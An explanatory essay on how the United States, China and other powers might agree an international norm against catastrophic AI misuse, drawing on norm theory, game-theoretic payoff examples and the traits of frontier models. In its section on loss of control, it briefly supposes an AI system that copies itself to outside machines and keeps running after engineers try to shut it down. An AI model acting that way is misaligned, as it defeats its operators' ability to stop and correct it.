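# How rival great powers could agree an international norm against catastrophic AI misuse

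## What a norm against catastrophic AI misuse is

An international norm against catastrophic AI misuse would be a shared expectation among states that nobody may deliberately use artificial intelligence to cause mass death or the collapse of vital systems such as electricity, water or hospitals. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, search the scientific literature and help plan long projects, and without safeguards they can do this for a poisoner as well as for a vaccine laboratory. Only a handful of countries lead their development, so a few governments could impose most of the restraints. But the United States, China and Russia, whose consent matters most, distrust one another.

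### Norms, political commitments and treaties

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because a norm concerns what is appropriate, a state follows one when it holds back from an attack because it thinks governments ought not to do such things and expects other governments to hold back too, but not when it simply lacks the means. When a state breaks a norm, other states disapprove, and the state that broke it usually feels obliged to explain itself.

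A political commitment is a public undertaking by a government that is not legally binding. One example is the United States' Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) reports that the declaration was criticized for not defining "responsible". A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that join it. The US National Intelligence Council's *The Future of International Norms* treats treaties as the typical form of a legal norm and adds that voluntary codes sometimes prepare the way for them.

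A norm can exist without either instrument. Women's suffrage spread in Latin America, where an international body promoted it, and spread in much the same way in regions where none did. Governments still argue hard about legal form. In Geneva, states have discussed autonomous weapons (weapons that pick and attack targets without human intervention) for more than ten years. They gave their expert group a mandate for 2024–26 to work out the elements of an instrument without deciding beforehand whether it would be legally binding, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

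Agreeing a text, adopting a norm and complying with it are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the other two. Governments agree a text when they settle its wording and endorse or sign it. They adopt the norm when they come to regard the conduct it prohibits as unacceptable, for themselves as well as for others. They comply when they refrain from that conduct.

The ban on anti-personnel land mines shows that a state can recognise a norm without joining the treaty or complying with it. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified the Ottawa treaty in December 1997, though these states only signed it then; ratification, the step by which a state accepts a treaty as binding, came later. The United States refused to join and went on relying on mines in South Korea. Yet American officials explained why Korea needed an exception, and Finnemore and Sikkink take those explanations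 as evidence that Washington recognised the emerging norm, since without one it would have had nothing to justify.

In the opposite case, which Sweijs and Romansky call "norm signalling", a state professes a norm to improve its reputation or gain a seat in certain discussions, but doesn't change its conduct. Counting signatures would wrongly record this as a success. But an observer who looked only at conduct would write off every norm that anyone had ever broken. Scholars whose work the National Intelligence Council summarises argue that a violation damages a norm less than other states' failure to condemn the violation. Finnemore and Sikkink also separate norms from behaviour because, if norms were defined as good behaviour, nobody could ask whether they cause it.

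### Misuse by groups, misuse by states, and loss of control

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to cause mass death or the collapse of vital systems. A terrorist group trying to make biological weapons might ask a frontier model to find the mistakes in its laboratory work. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to make such weapons and failed. A government might use AI systems to search for flaws in the software that runs a rival's power grid, then use those flaws to cut off the electricity in midwinter.

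Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep a large computing job running, and the system copies itself to outside machines and keeps running after the engineers try to shut it down. A rule against malicious use would not cover this case, because nobody meant any harm. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems vastly more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI).

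A government has to handle each of these dangers differently. It must restrain its own armed forces and intelligence services to prevent misuse by states, and police companies and individuals on its territory to prevent misuse by groups. To prevent loss of control, everyone who builds or runs the systems must take care, including people with good intentions.

Many proposals cover all three anyway, and there are technical reasons for doing so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat (actors with the intention and ability to do harm), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let them succeed) and consequence (the damage that follows). AI may raise all of these together. Poor oversight of a powerful model is a vulnerability when the danger comes from people, but if the model escapes its operators, the model itself becomes the threat. The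 report's remedies include testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting models against theft, controlling access and reporting incidents. All of these would help against a terrorist, and most would also help against a system that nobody can stop.

A broad text also spares negotiators from having to settle what makes AI dangerous. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, in which Goldberg introduces an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, notes that governments disagree about this. Dwan, who worked on the negotiation of the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalls developing countries asking whether talk of "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. Some experts see AI as a powerful but manageable technology whose main dangers are uneven adoption, brittle use and the spread of capability to more people, while others expect increasingly autonomous systems and worry most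 about control. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese state news agency reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control, which covers both groups' concerns (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). However, Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that clear and specific norms work better than ambiguous and complex ones, and every danger added to a text makes it harder to say what counts as a breach.

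US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent referred in November 2026 to "dangerous" Chinese AI models already in use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was a rival's accusation, made while arguing that American laboratories must stay ahead, and it does not establish how much the models added to what the attackers could have done without them. On biology, the Federation of American Scientists concluded in May 2026, after workshops that drew more than 300 people, that a system which helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments. However, its report also calls the performance of frontier systems uneven, and analysing data is a long way from growing and releasing a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the work. Neither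 source measures the danger, but governments can worry about an epidemic or a blackout without knowing precisely how likely it is.

### How norms spread

Sweijs and Romansky call Finnemore's work on how norms arise "foundational", and most of the subject's vocabulary comes from the article she wrote with Sikkink. The article describes a norm's life cycle in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between the first two.

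A norm emerges because particular people promote it. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs. Their best example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and through it pressed for a treaty under which armies would treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral. Promoters need an organisation to work from, and they need to reframe conduct that had seemed natural as wrong. They also have to take account of the interests of those they want to persuade. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of war, and that protecting the wounded was compatible with their own war aims.

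A norm reaches its tipping point when a critical mass of states has accepted it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about one-third of all states accept the norm. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, twenty states had accepted women's suffrage, roughly a third of those then in existence. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines gained support faster. About 60 states, again around a third, supported it by May 1997, and a large number of states signed it that December.

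Which states adopt the norm also matters. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain made them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped to set off the rush of states to join. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. On this account, a norm can spread without the support of every critical state, as the land-mine norm did without the United States.

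During the cascade, governments that have accepted the norm press the others to adopt it through praise and censure, sometimes backed by material rewards or sanctions. Campaigners and international organisations publicise violations. Governments yield to this pressure because they want legitimacy at home and abroad, they want to belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit that professionals learn in training and people stop debating. For example, few people now question whether medical staff should have immunity in war.

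Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement never did, although it shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink call their ideas about critical mass tentative, and say nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. Their model is a poor forecasting tool, since women's suffrage took eighty years to tip and the ban on land mines took only a few.

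Counting states is especially misleading for AI. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is far more than a third of the UN's 193 members, but voicing concern is not the same as accepting a standard of conduct. Even real support may not be enough when critical states hold out. Most countries favoured work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the Geneva talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking for two more years and no commitment to binding limits, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported; activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others. Similarly, no state that possesses nuclear weapons supports the Treaty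 on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021.

Finnemore and Sikkink built their account mostly on humanitarian and rights norms, so it is unclear whether it applies to security rivals. They did include the laws of war, which they chose because norms seemed least likely to matter there. But suffrage, the protection of the wounded and the land-mine ban did not require great powers to give up anything they thought decisive against one another, and when the United States judged that it needed its mines in Korea, it did not join the ban. The pressure that drives a cascade also depends on governments wanting the good opinion of those that have already joined. Sweijs and Romansky point out that a government's decision depends partly on whether it sees earlier adopters as partners or as potential foes, and a rival's enthusiasm for a rule may well make a government suspicious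 of it.

The content of the norm could both help and hinder its spread. Finnemore and Sikkink report a hypothesis, from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. An engineered epidemic would harm innocent people, but the chain from a model's release to an outbreak involves many people. The National Intelligence Council is pessimistic about norms in general, but expects major powers to keep upholding those that benefit all sides. If that is right, self-interest may have to motivate rivals in the way that esteem and conformity motivated the supporters of the mine ban.

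As of December 2026, the United States and China have a few limited undertakings on AI. These include a dialogue agreed in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and an unwritten understanding that humans will take part in military decisions that use AI. There is no global rule against catastrophic misuse. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussing a framework for AI's risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

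## Judging whether rivals have a reason to agree

The United States and China could both fear an engineered epidemic and still fail to agree a rule against causing one, because each would have to hold back without knowing whether the other was too. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when a rule would serve both sides and when each would do better to break it.

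### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, two players choose between restraint and breach without seeing the other's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaching, whatever the other does, so both breach and end up worse off than if they had both held back. In an assurance game, each player prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint.

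Political scientists often call the assurance game a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who keep to their posts trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a meal he likes less and the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the story to explain why states can fail to reach a goal they share. A hunter may want the stag most and still leave his post, because he thinks his neighbour has misunderstood the plan or won't be able to resist a rabbit. If he voices this suspicion, the others start to doubt him and become more likely to leave too.

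Suppose that two countries are deciding whether to keep a rule, and that each values the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival holds back | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country breaches** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival complies. Complying is then worth 4*p* on average, and breaching is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Complying is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* exceeds 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply should therefore breach, although it would much prefer that both complied.

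If the value of breaching alone rises from 3 to 5, a breach is worth 2 + 3*p*, and restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain that its rival would comply would do better by breaching, because 5 is more than 4. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, evidence of a rival's good faith can lead a government to restrain itself, but in a prisoner's dilemma the government learns from it only that it could gain by cheating.

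Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can have a reason to cooperate if they face it repeatedly. Suppose the two countries face the same choice many times and one breach ends restraint for good. A country that breaches gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while a country that holds back gets 4 each time. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one in three. However, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that such bargains depend on the victim of a breach still being able to retaliate. With very powerful AI, as with nuclear weapons in a world that had none, a single breach might make retaliation impossible.

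### The security dilemma

Rousseau's hunters don't threaten one another, but states do, often without meaning to. In what Jervis calls the security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so the Germans had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. AI research creates the same problem. A government laboratory that uses a model to find flaws in the software of its own power grid learns both how to repair them and how to attack another country that runs the same software.

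Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. In the example above, a country that holds back alone gets 0. If it could recover from being cheated, so that this outcome was worth 1, restraint would be the better choice once the chance of the rival complying passed 1/2 instead of 2/3. A resilient country can also wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor reveal his intentions before acting, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Jervis thought the conditions for cooperation were best when a state would lose little if others cheated on it but a lot if cooperation collapsed altogether.

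Governments disagree about how large a loss they could survive. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Both groups could have agreed on every fact about Soviet intentions and still recommended different policies. People disagree about AI in the same way. Those who expect the leading country to dominate the rest see far more danger in holding back than those who expect the others to catch up.

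A government may also leave mutual restraint out of its calculations. In 1903 a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. It favoured building. Jervis notes that the memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the analysis.

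### When the danger comes from third parties

A terrorist who makes a pathogen with the help of an AI model threatens both the country that built the model and that country's rivals. Their governments therefore share an interest in preventing the attack, but whether any of them should act alone depends on how attackers choose their tools.

Suppose each country would lose 100 units from an attack, whichever country's models the attackers used. The chance that a country's models are misused is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, and a country that installs safeguards loses 5 units. These numbers, too, are illustrative.

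The two countries' models may be independent sources of danger, perhaps because different groups have access to each. If the rival guards its models and the country does not, the chance of an attack is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%. The country's own safeguards reduce that to about 2%, and its expected loss falls by 8.9. If the rival does not guard its models, the same safeguards reduce the chance of an attack from 19% to 10.9%, and the expected loss falls by 8.1. Both reductions exceed the safeguards' cost of 5, so each country should install them whatever the other does, even without a treaty or trust. Each would still like the other to install safeguards, because they would reduce its expected loss by just as much as its own do.

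But attackers who can reach both countries' models may use whichever are less guarded. The chance of an attack is then 10% unless both countries install safeguards, and 1% if both do. Let *q* be the chance that the rival installs them. A country that installs safeguards faces an expected cost of 5 + *q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 15 − 9*q*, while a country that does not faces 10. Installing safeguards therefore lowers a country's expected cost only when *q* exceeds 5/9.

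| Expected cost to the country, including safeguards | Rival guards its models | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent sources:** country guards | 7.0 | 15.9 |
| **Independent sources:** country does not guard | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| **Attackers use the weaker source:** country guards | 6 | 15 |
| **Attackers use the weaker source:** country does not guard | 10 | 10 |

Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these cases. Anyone can misuse a model whose files are free to download, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can check its customers. If a third country offered an unguarded model that attackers could choose to use, the first two countries could both pay for safeguards and still face a 10% chance of attack.

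Commercial rivalry can also spoil the arrangement. Suppose attackers use the weaker source, and a country that skips safeguards while its rival pays for them wins customers worth 5. Its net loss is then 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 it would lose if both countries installed safeguards. Both governments still fear terrorism, but each now does better by skipping safeguards when the other installs them, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

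In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system that can match people at most valuable tasks. He guesses that AGI's most worrying effect on national security would be to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in limiting this, but that the technology's civilian benefits would make cooperation extremely difficult. His chapter supports the view that the shared interest exists, but does not establish whether either government would make the sacrifices needed to act on it.

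### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

A shared fear of terrorists is not enough reason to agree when states hope to gain from powerful AI themselves. Katzke and Futerman (2024) claim in *The Manhattan Trap* that states are in an assurance game even when racing to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that they attribute to people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well-informed actors that care above all about survival. Without defending these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts them should conclude that racing is extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

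One danger of racing for a decisive advantage is war, because such an advantage would have to undermine the rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first. The racing state might avoid an attack if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be little reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be very hard at the necessary scale. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

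Another danger is loss of control, since a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped its operators. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very rapid jump in capability would produce a decisive lead, because rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene, and that such a jump would leave engineers little time to develop controls. Finally, the few people who controlled a superintelligent system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a US victory might destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

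A state that raced alone would face all of these dangers, so Katzke and Futerman rank breaching alone below mutual restraint. On the reading that fits their description of the game, their payoff table gives a state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for breaching alone, 1 for mutual breach and 0 for restraint alone. Restraint is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also show restraint exceeds 1/9. They conclude that governments could manage with imperfect verification, even if it gave only weak evidence of compliance. However, the low threshold comes entirely from the payoffs, and the 10 reflects a judgement about how terrible racing would be.

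Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse that decision.

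### Testing its assumptions

Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. An attacker trying to disarm such a power would have to get an enormous number of things right at the first attempt, with no way to rehearse. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, vary its plans at random or deliver bombs by means other than missiles. If he is right, a country that held back would lose less than the advocates of racing fear. But rivals would also have less reason to start a war over a superintelligence project, which would remove much of the danger of racing described in *The Manhattan Trap* and make restraint less urgent.

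However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do, whether or not they are right. A government could attack a data centre because it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail.

The assumption that states only want to survive is weaker still. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim might well value breaching alone above mutual restraint. The danger to democracy may not deter every leader either, since a ruler who already faces few checks could welcome more power at home. And a government that trusted its engineers to keep control of its AI, and its own deterrent to prevent an attack, would have little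 fear of racing alone. If it valued racing alone above 10 instead of at 2, Katzke and Futerman's game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Some experts do not accept that a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can only guess at one another's capabilities, so a quicker and more open race could make miscalculation less likely. In the same collection, Miles Brundage answers that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being open with one another while they race, but a state that expects a decisive advantage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

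The argument about superintelligence applies only partly to a norm against misuse. Katzke and Futerman suggest separate agreements for systems that could design biological weapons or automate cyberwarfare. A government that used existing AI tools to black out a rival's cities would risk retaliation, but not necessarily the loss of control over a superintelligent system or the collapse of its own constitution. Because breaking the norm unilaterally carries fewer dangers, governments would be more tempted to do it.

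### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics can accept this arithmetic but object that the examples above assume each country cares only about its own payoff. Governments that expect to fight or coerce one another also care about relative gains, meaning who gains more, because a rival can use an advantage gained now in a later dispute.

Even a moderate concern of this kind can change the game. In the original assurance game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a government might add to its own payoff some fraction *w* of its lead over the rival. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, since neither side is ahead. Breaching alone is now worth 3 + 3*w*, because the government gets 3 and leads its rival, which gets 0, by 3. If *w* is greater than 1/3, breaching alone beats mutual restraint and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Scholars disagree about how common such situations are. In *Realism, Neoliberalism,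 and Cooperation*, Jervis argues that realists, who stress the struggle for power and security, and neoliberals, who put more faith in cooperation and institutions, differ over how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states are seeking security, rather than over how much conflict there is.

The leading country has a particular reason to refuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to hesitate before giving up a technological lead, and warn that political leaders can be so attached to an advantage that they misjudge how long it will last. Harry Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer had given him good reasons to think it soon would. A government that doesn't know whether it will win a race may want rules that limit the harm to the loser. As it grows more confident of winning, it loses interest in such rules or prefers rules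 that keep others out.

The follower has the opposite worry, that a rule will keep it behind. A rule that lets a few leading states keep a technology and denies it to everyone else makes the gap between them permanent. Limits on how far anyone may develop AI tend to let followers catch up, which they may like but the leader will not. Negotiators who redraft a rule to satisfy one side can therefore easily lose the other's support.

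In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel accepts that the stakes call for cooperation between the United States and China, but considers it unlikely. He thinks near-equality with an uncooperative China would be hazardous because each side would lower its standards to get ahead, so he wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can. He considers China's poor safety culture probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, and thinks that spreading American AI around the world may do more good than limited diplomatic agreements. He adds that China has encouraged developing countries' suspicion of safety rules, to America's disadvantage.

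History gives the sceptics further support. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for a case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and found no clear example. Several famous treaties seem to contradict them, and they explain why each does not:

- The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. But a pathogen could harm the side that released it, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The convention had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union, among others, flagrantly violated it.
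- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in space, not their development. Few people then thought that weapons in space would be militarily effective, and states could easily see what others put there.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance at the time. Once the technology began to look workable, the United States withdrew.

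These cases suggest that the leading powers will not give up advanced AI if it proves as useful to armed forces as its promoters expect and has no substitute.

### Replies to the sceptics

The historical finding concerns limits on development, whereas a norm against catastrophic misuse would mainly limit what people and governments do with AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues find strong precedent for a different arrangement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a few powers keep a dangerous technology from spreading and accept norms on their own use of it. Major powers find this easier to accept because it protects their position and because one state's cheating matters less to them, since the tenth state to acquire a nuclear weapon upsets the balance of power far less than the first. This precedent is encouraging for rules that keep AI-assisted weapons from terrorists, but much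 less so for hopes that the great powers will stop building military AI.

The finding also rests on a small number of cases, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a weapon states gave up had never mattered much. But British analysts said at the time that biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. If the finding holds, it can help negotiators choose which AI misuses to target. An AI-designed pathogen could spread back to the country that released it, and nuclear powers already have a deterrent, so they should find such pathogens fairly easy to forgo. Governments will probably find it harder to renounce AI-assisted attacks on a rival's power grid, because these leave the attacker's own grid untouched and few other weapons could do so much damage without open war.

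Concern for relative gains is also less of an obstacle to cooperation when the danger comes from third parties. Suppose that the two countries' models are independent sources of danger and the rival has no safeguards. If a country installs safeguards on its own models, it gains 8.1 in security and gives up 5, for a net gain of 3.1. Its rival also gains 8.1 but gives up nothing, so the country falls behind by 5. It should still go ahead if it weighs its relative position less than about 0.6 times as heavily as its own welfare. In the earlier game, restraint failed once that weight passed 1/3. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning behind the difference applies generally, because an epidemic that harms both countries gives neither of them much of a lead.

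Followers may accept a division between haves and have-nots if they receive something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to develop them, accepted intrusive inspections and received help with civilian nuclear energy. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that AI's leaders could similarly share a model's benefits with other countries without handing over the model. That might satisfy a small country that mostly wants better medicine, but it would be unlikely to satisfy China, which wants to build its own frontier models. China would be more likely to consent to a rule that treated it as one of the haves.

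Drexel's alternative depends on the United States extending its lead and keeping it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it can do so safely. If spies can steal a model or the research behind it, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, China will keep pace. If they can't, China may feel threatened enough to attack the American project. This dilemma is sharpest when the lead promises military dominance, so it is a weaker objection to the ordinary commercial advantage that American companies seek.

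Drexel doesn't rule diplomacy out either. Of the four areas he examines, he gives catastrophic risks the best prospects for cooperation, at "medium-low", and he recommends that the United States keep trying to establish norms on AI safety. By the time he wrote, in April 2025, the two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and had affirmed that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue and the understanding on military decisions that they reached in autumn 2026 show that further agreement was possible even on military AI, where he rated the prospects as low. But the dialogue commits the two countries only to talk, and the understanding is unwritten, so neither shows that they would accept a restraint that required them to give up something important.

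### Questions to ask of a proposed rule

Governments can disagree about the payoffs, and the same country may face different games under different rules. These questions help identify which game a particular rule would create.

- **If the rival were certain to comply, would a country still gain by breaching?** If so, the rule creates a prisoner's dilemma, and better information will not be enough. The parties need penalties, rewards or the prospect of many future dealings to make cheating unprofitable. If not, they mainly need evidence of each other's compliance.
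- **Does compliance protect a country even when its rival cheats?** Safeguards may do so when each country's models are an independent source of danger. A government can then start at once, and use negotiations to persuade others to follow.
- **What would a country lose by being the only one to comply, and could it recover in time?** Rules that leave room for defensive research, such as work on vaccines or on repairing software, reduce this loss. They may also alarm a rival that can't tell the research from preparations for an attack.
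- **How would the rule change the ranking of the parties?** Negotiators should put this to the leader and the follower separately, since a clause that reassures one may be the other's reason to refuse.
- **Can another weapon do the same job?** A state that would give up something irreplaceable will want far stronger assurances than one that would give up something it hardly needs.
- **Has each government compared breaching with mutual restraint?** An official who asks only whether it is better to race or to let the rival race alone will recommend racing, as the author of the Seistan memorandum recommended a railway.
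- **Would the answers survive a change of leader?** Jervis warns that decision-makers cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content with the existing order today may want to overturn it later. A rule is safer if a country can discover such a change, and respond to it, before it has lost the means to defend itself.

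## Allowing for what makes AI different

Most of what governments know about agreeing restraints with rivals comes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. AI differs from all of them, but the differences matter more for some rules than for others. A limit on development stops people from building a technology, or from building it beyond a certain point, whereas a norm on use only prohibits certain uses of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 set a norm on use by prohibiting the use of poison gas and bacteria in war, but governments remained free to make and store both.

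### The same model does civilian and military work

A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds, are the same whether the user wants to repair a hospital's software or break into it. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransoms and write threatening notes (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*). A maker's disapproval doesn't prevent misuse. The Chinese company DJI opposes any military use of its drones, but both sides in the war in Ukraine fly them in huge numbers.

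Many technologies can be misused, and Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the terrorist group ISIS using Toyota pick-up trucks. They think AI is more troubling because it reduces the skill attackers need and lets them operate on a larger scale. It may also make new kinds of harm possible. In one experiment, researchers showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules.

Like AI, nuclear technology is dual-use, but inspectors can measure the difference between fuel and bomb material. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. Chemistry is a closer match for AI. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and Germany released it on Allied troops at Ypres in 1915. When governments eventually banned chemical weapons, they avoided banning chlorine itself by making the ban depend on a chemical's intended purpose.

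A norm on AI misuse could prohibit using AI to make a weapon while still allowing vaccine research, whereas a limit on AI development would block both. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, since most have peaceful uses or aren't tied to a particular harm. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Maas's book, that bans with clear red lines have a better record, though somebody must still define the harm.

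### Nobody can recall a copied model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what these users do or take the model back. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the same freedom.

Nuclear material can't be copied the way AI model weights can. A thief has to physically remove it, which leaves the owner with less. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites work that finds no direct nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Biology offers a closer parallel because pathogens reproduce and a genetic sequence is information that can be published, as scientists did with the 1918 influenza virus's sequence in 2005. But making a virus from its sequence takes a laboratory and considerable skill, while anyone with suitable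 computers can run downloaded weights.

Open-weight models have followed the frontier closely. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

Developers can shorten the delay by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. Distillation transfers only selected skills, but it can be quick. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Moonshot AI, another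 Chinese developer, of using "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). Anthropic had introduced Fable 5 that June, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot needed three months at most, though this doesn't show how close Kimi K3 came to matching Fable 5.

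This is a serious obstacle to keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, who can use whichever model is least guarded. The few months' delay still has some value, since companies can use it to fix software flaws before everyone has a tool for finding them, and governments can continue to police the physical steps of an attack, such as buying pathogens. A promise by governments not to misuse AI themselves is less affected, because a commitment not to black out a city, for example, applies whether the military uses an open or a closed model.

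### Companies hold the systems

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so a treaty signed by a government bound the people who controlled them. With frontier AI, a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman stresses that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves.

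Events in 2026 support both points. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model to test before release. The US government had also used export controls to temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Both reports appear in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

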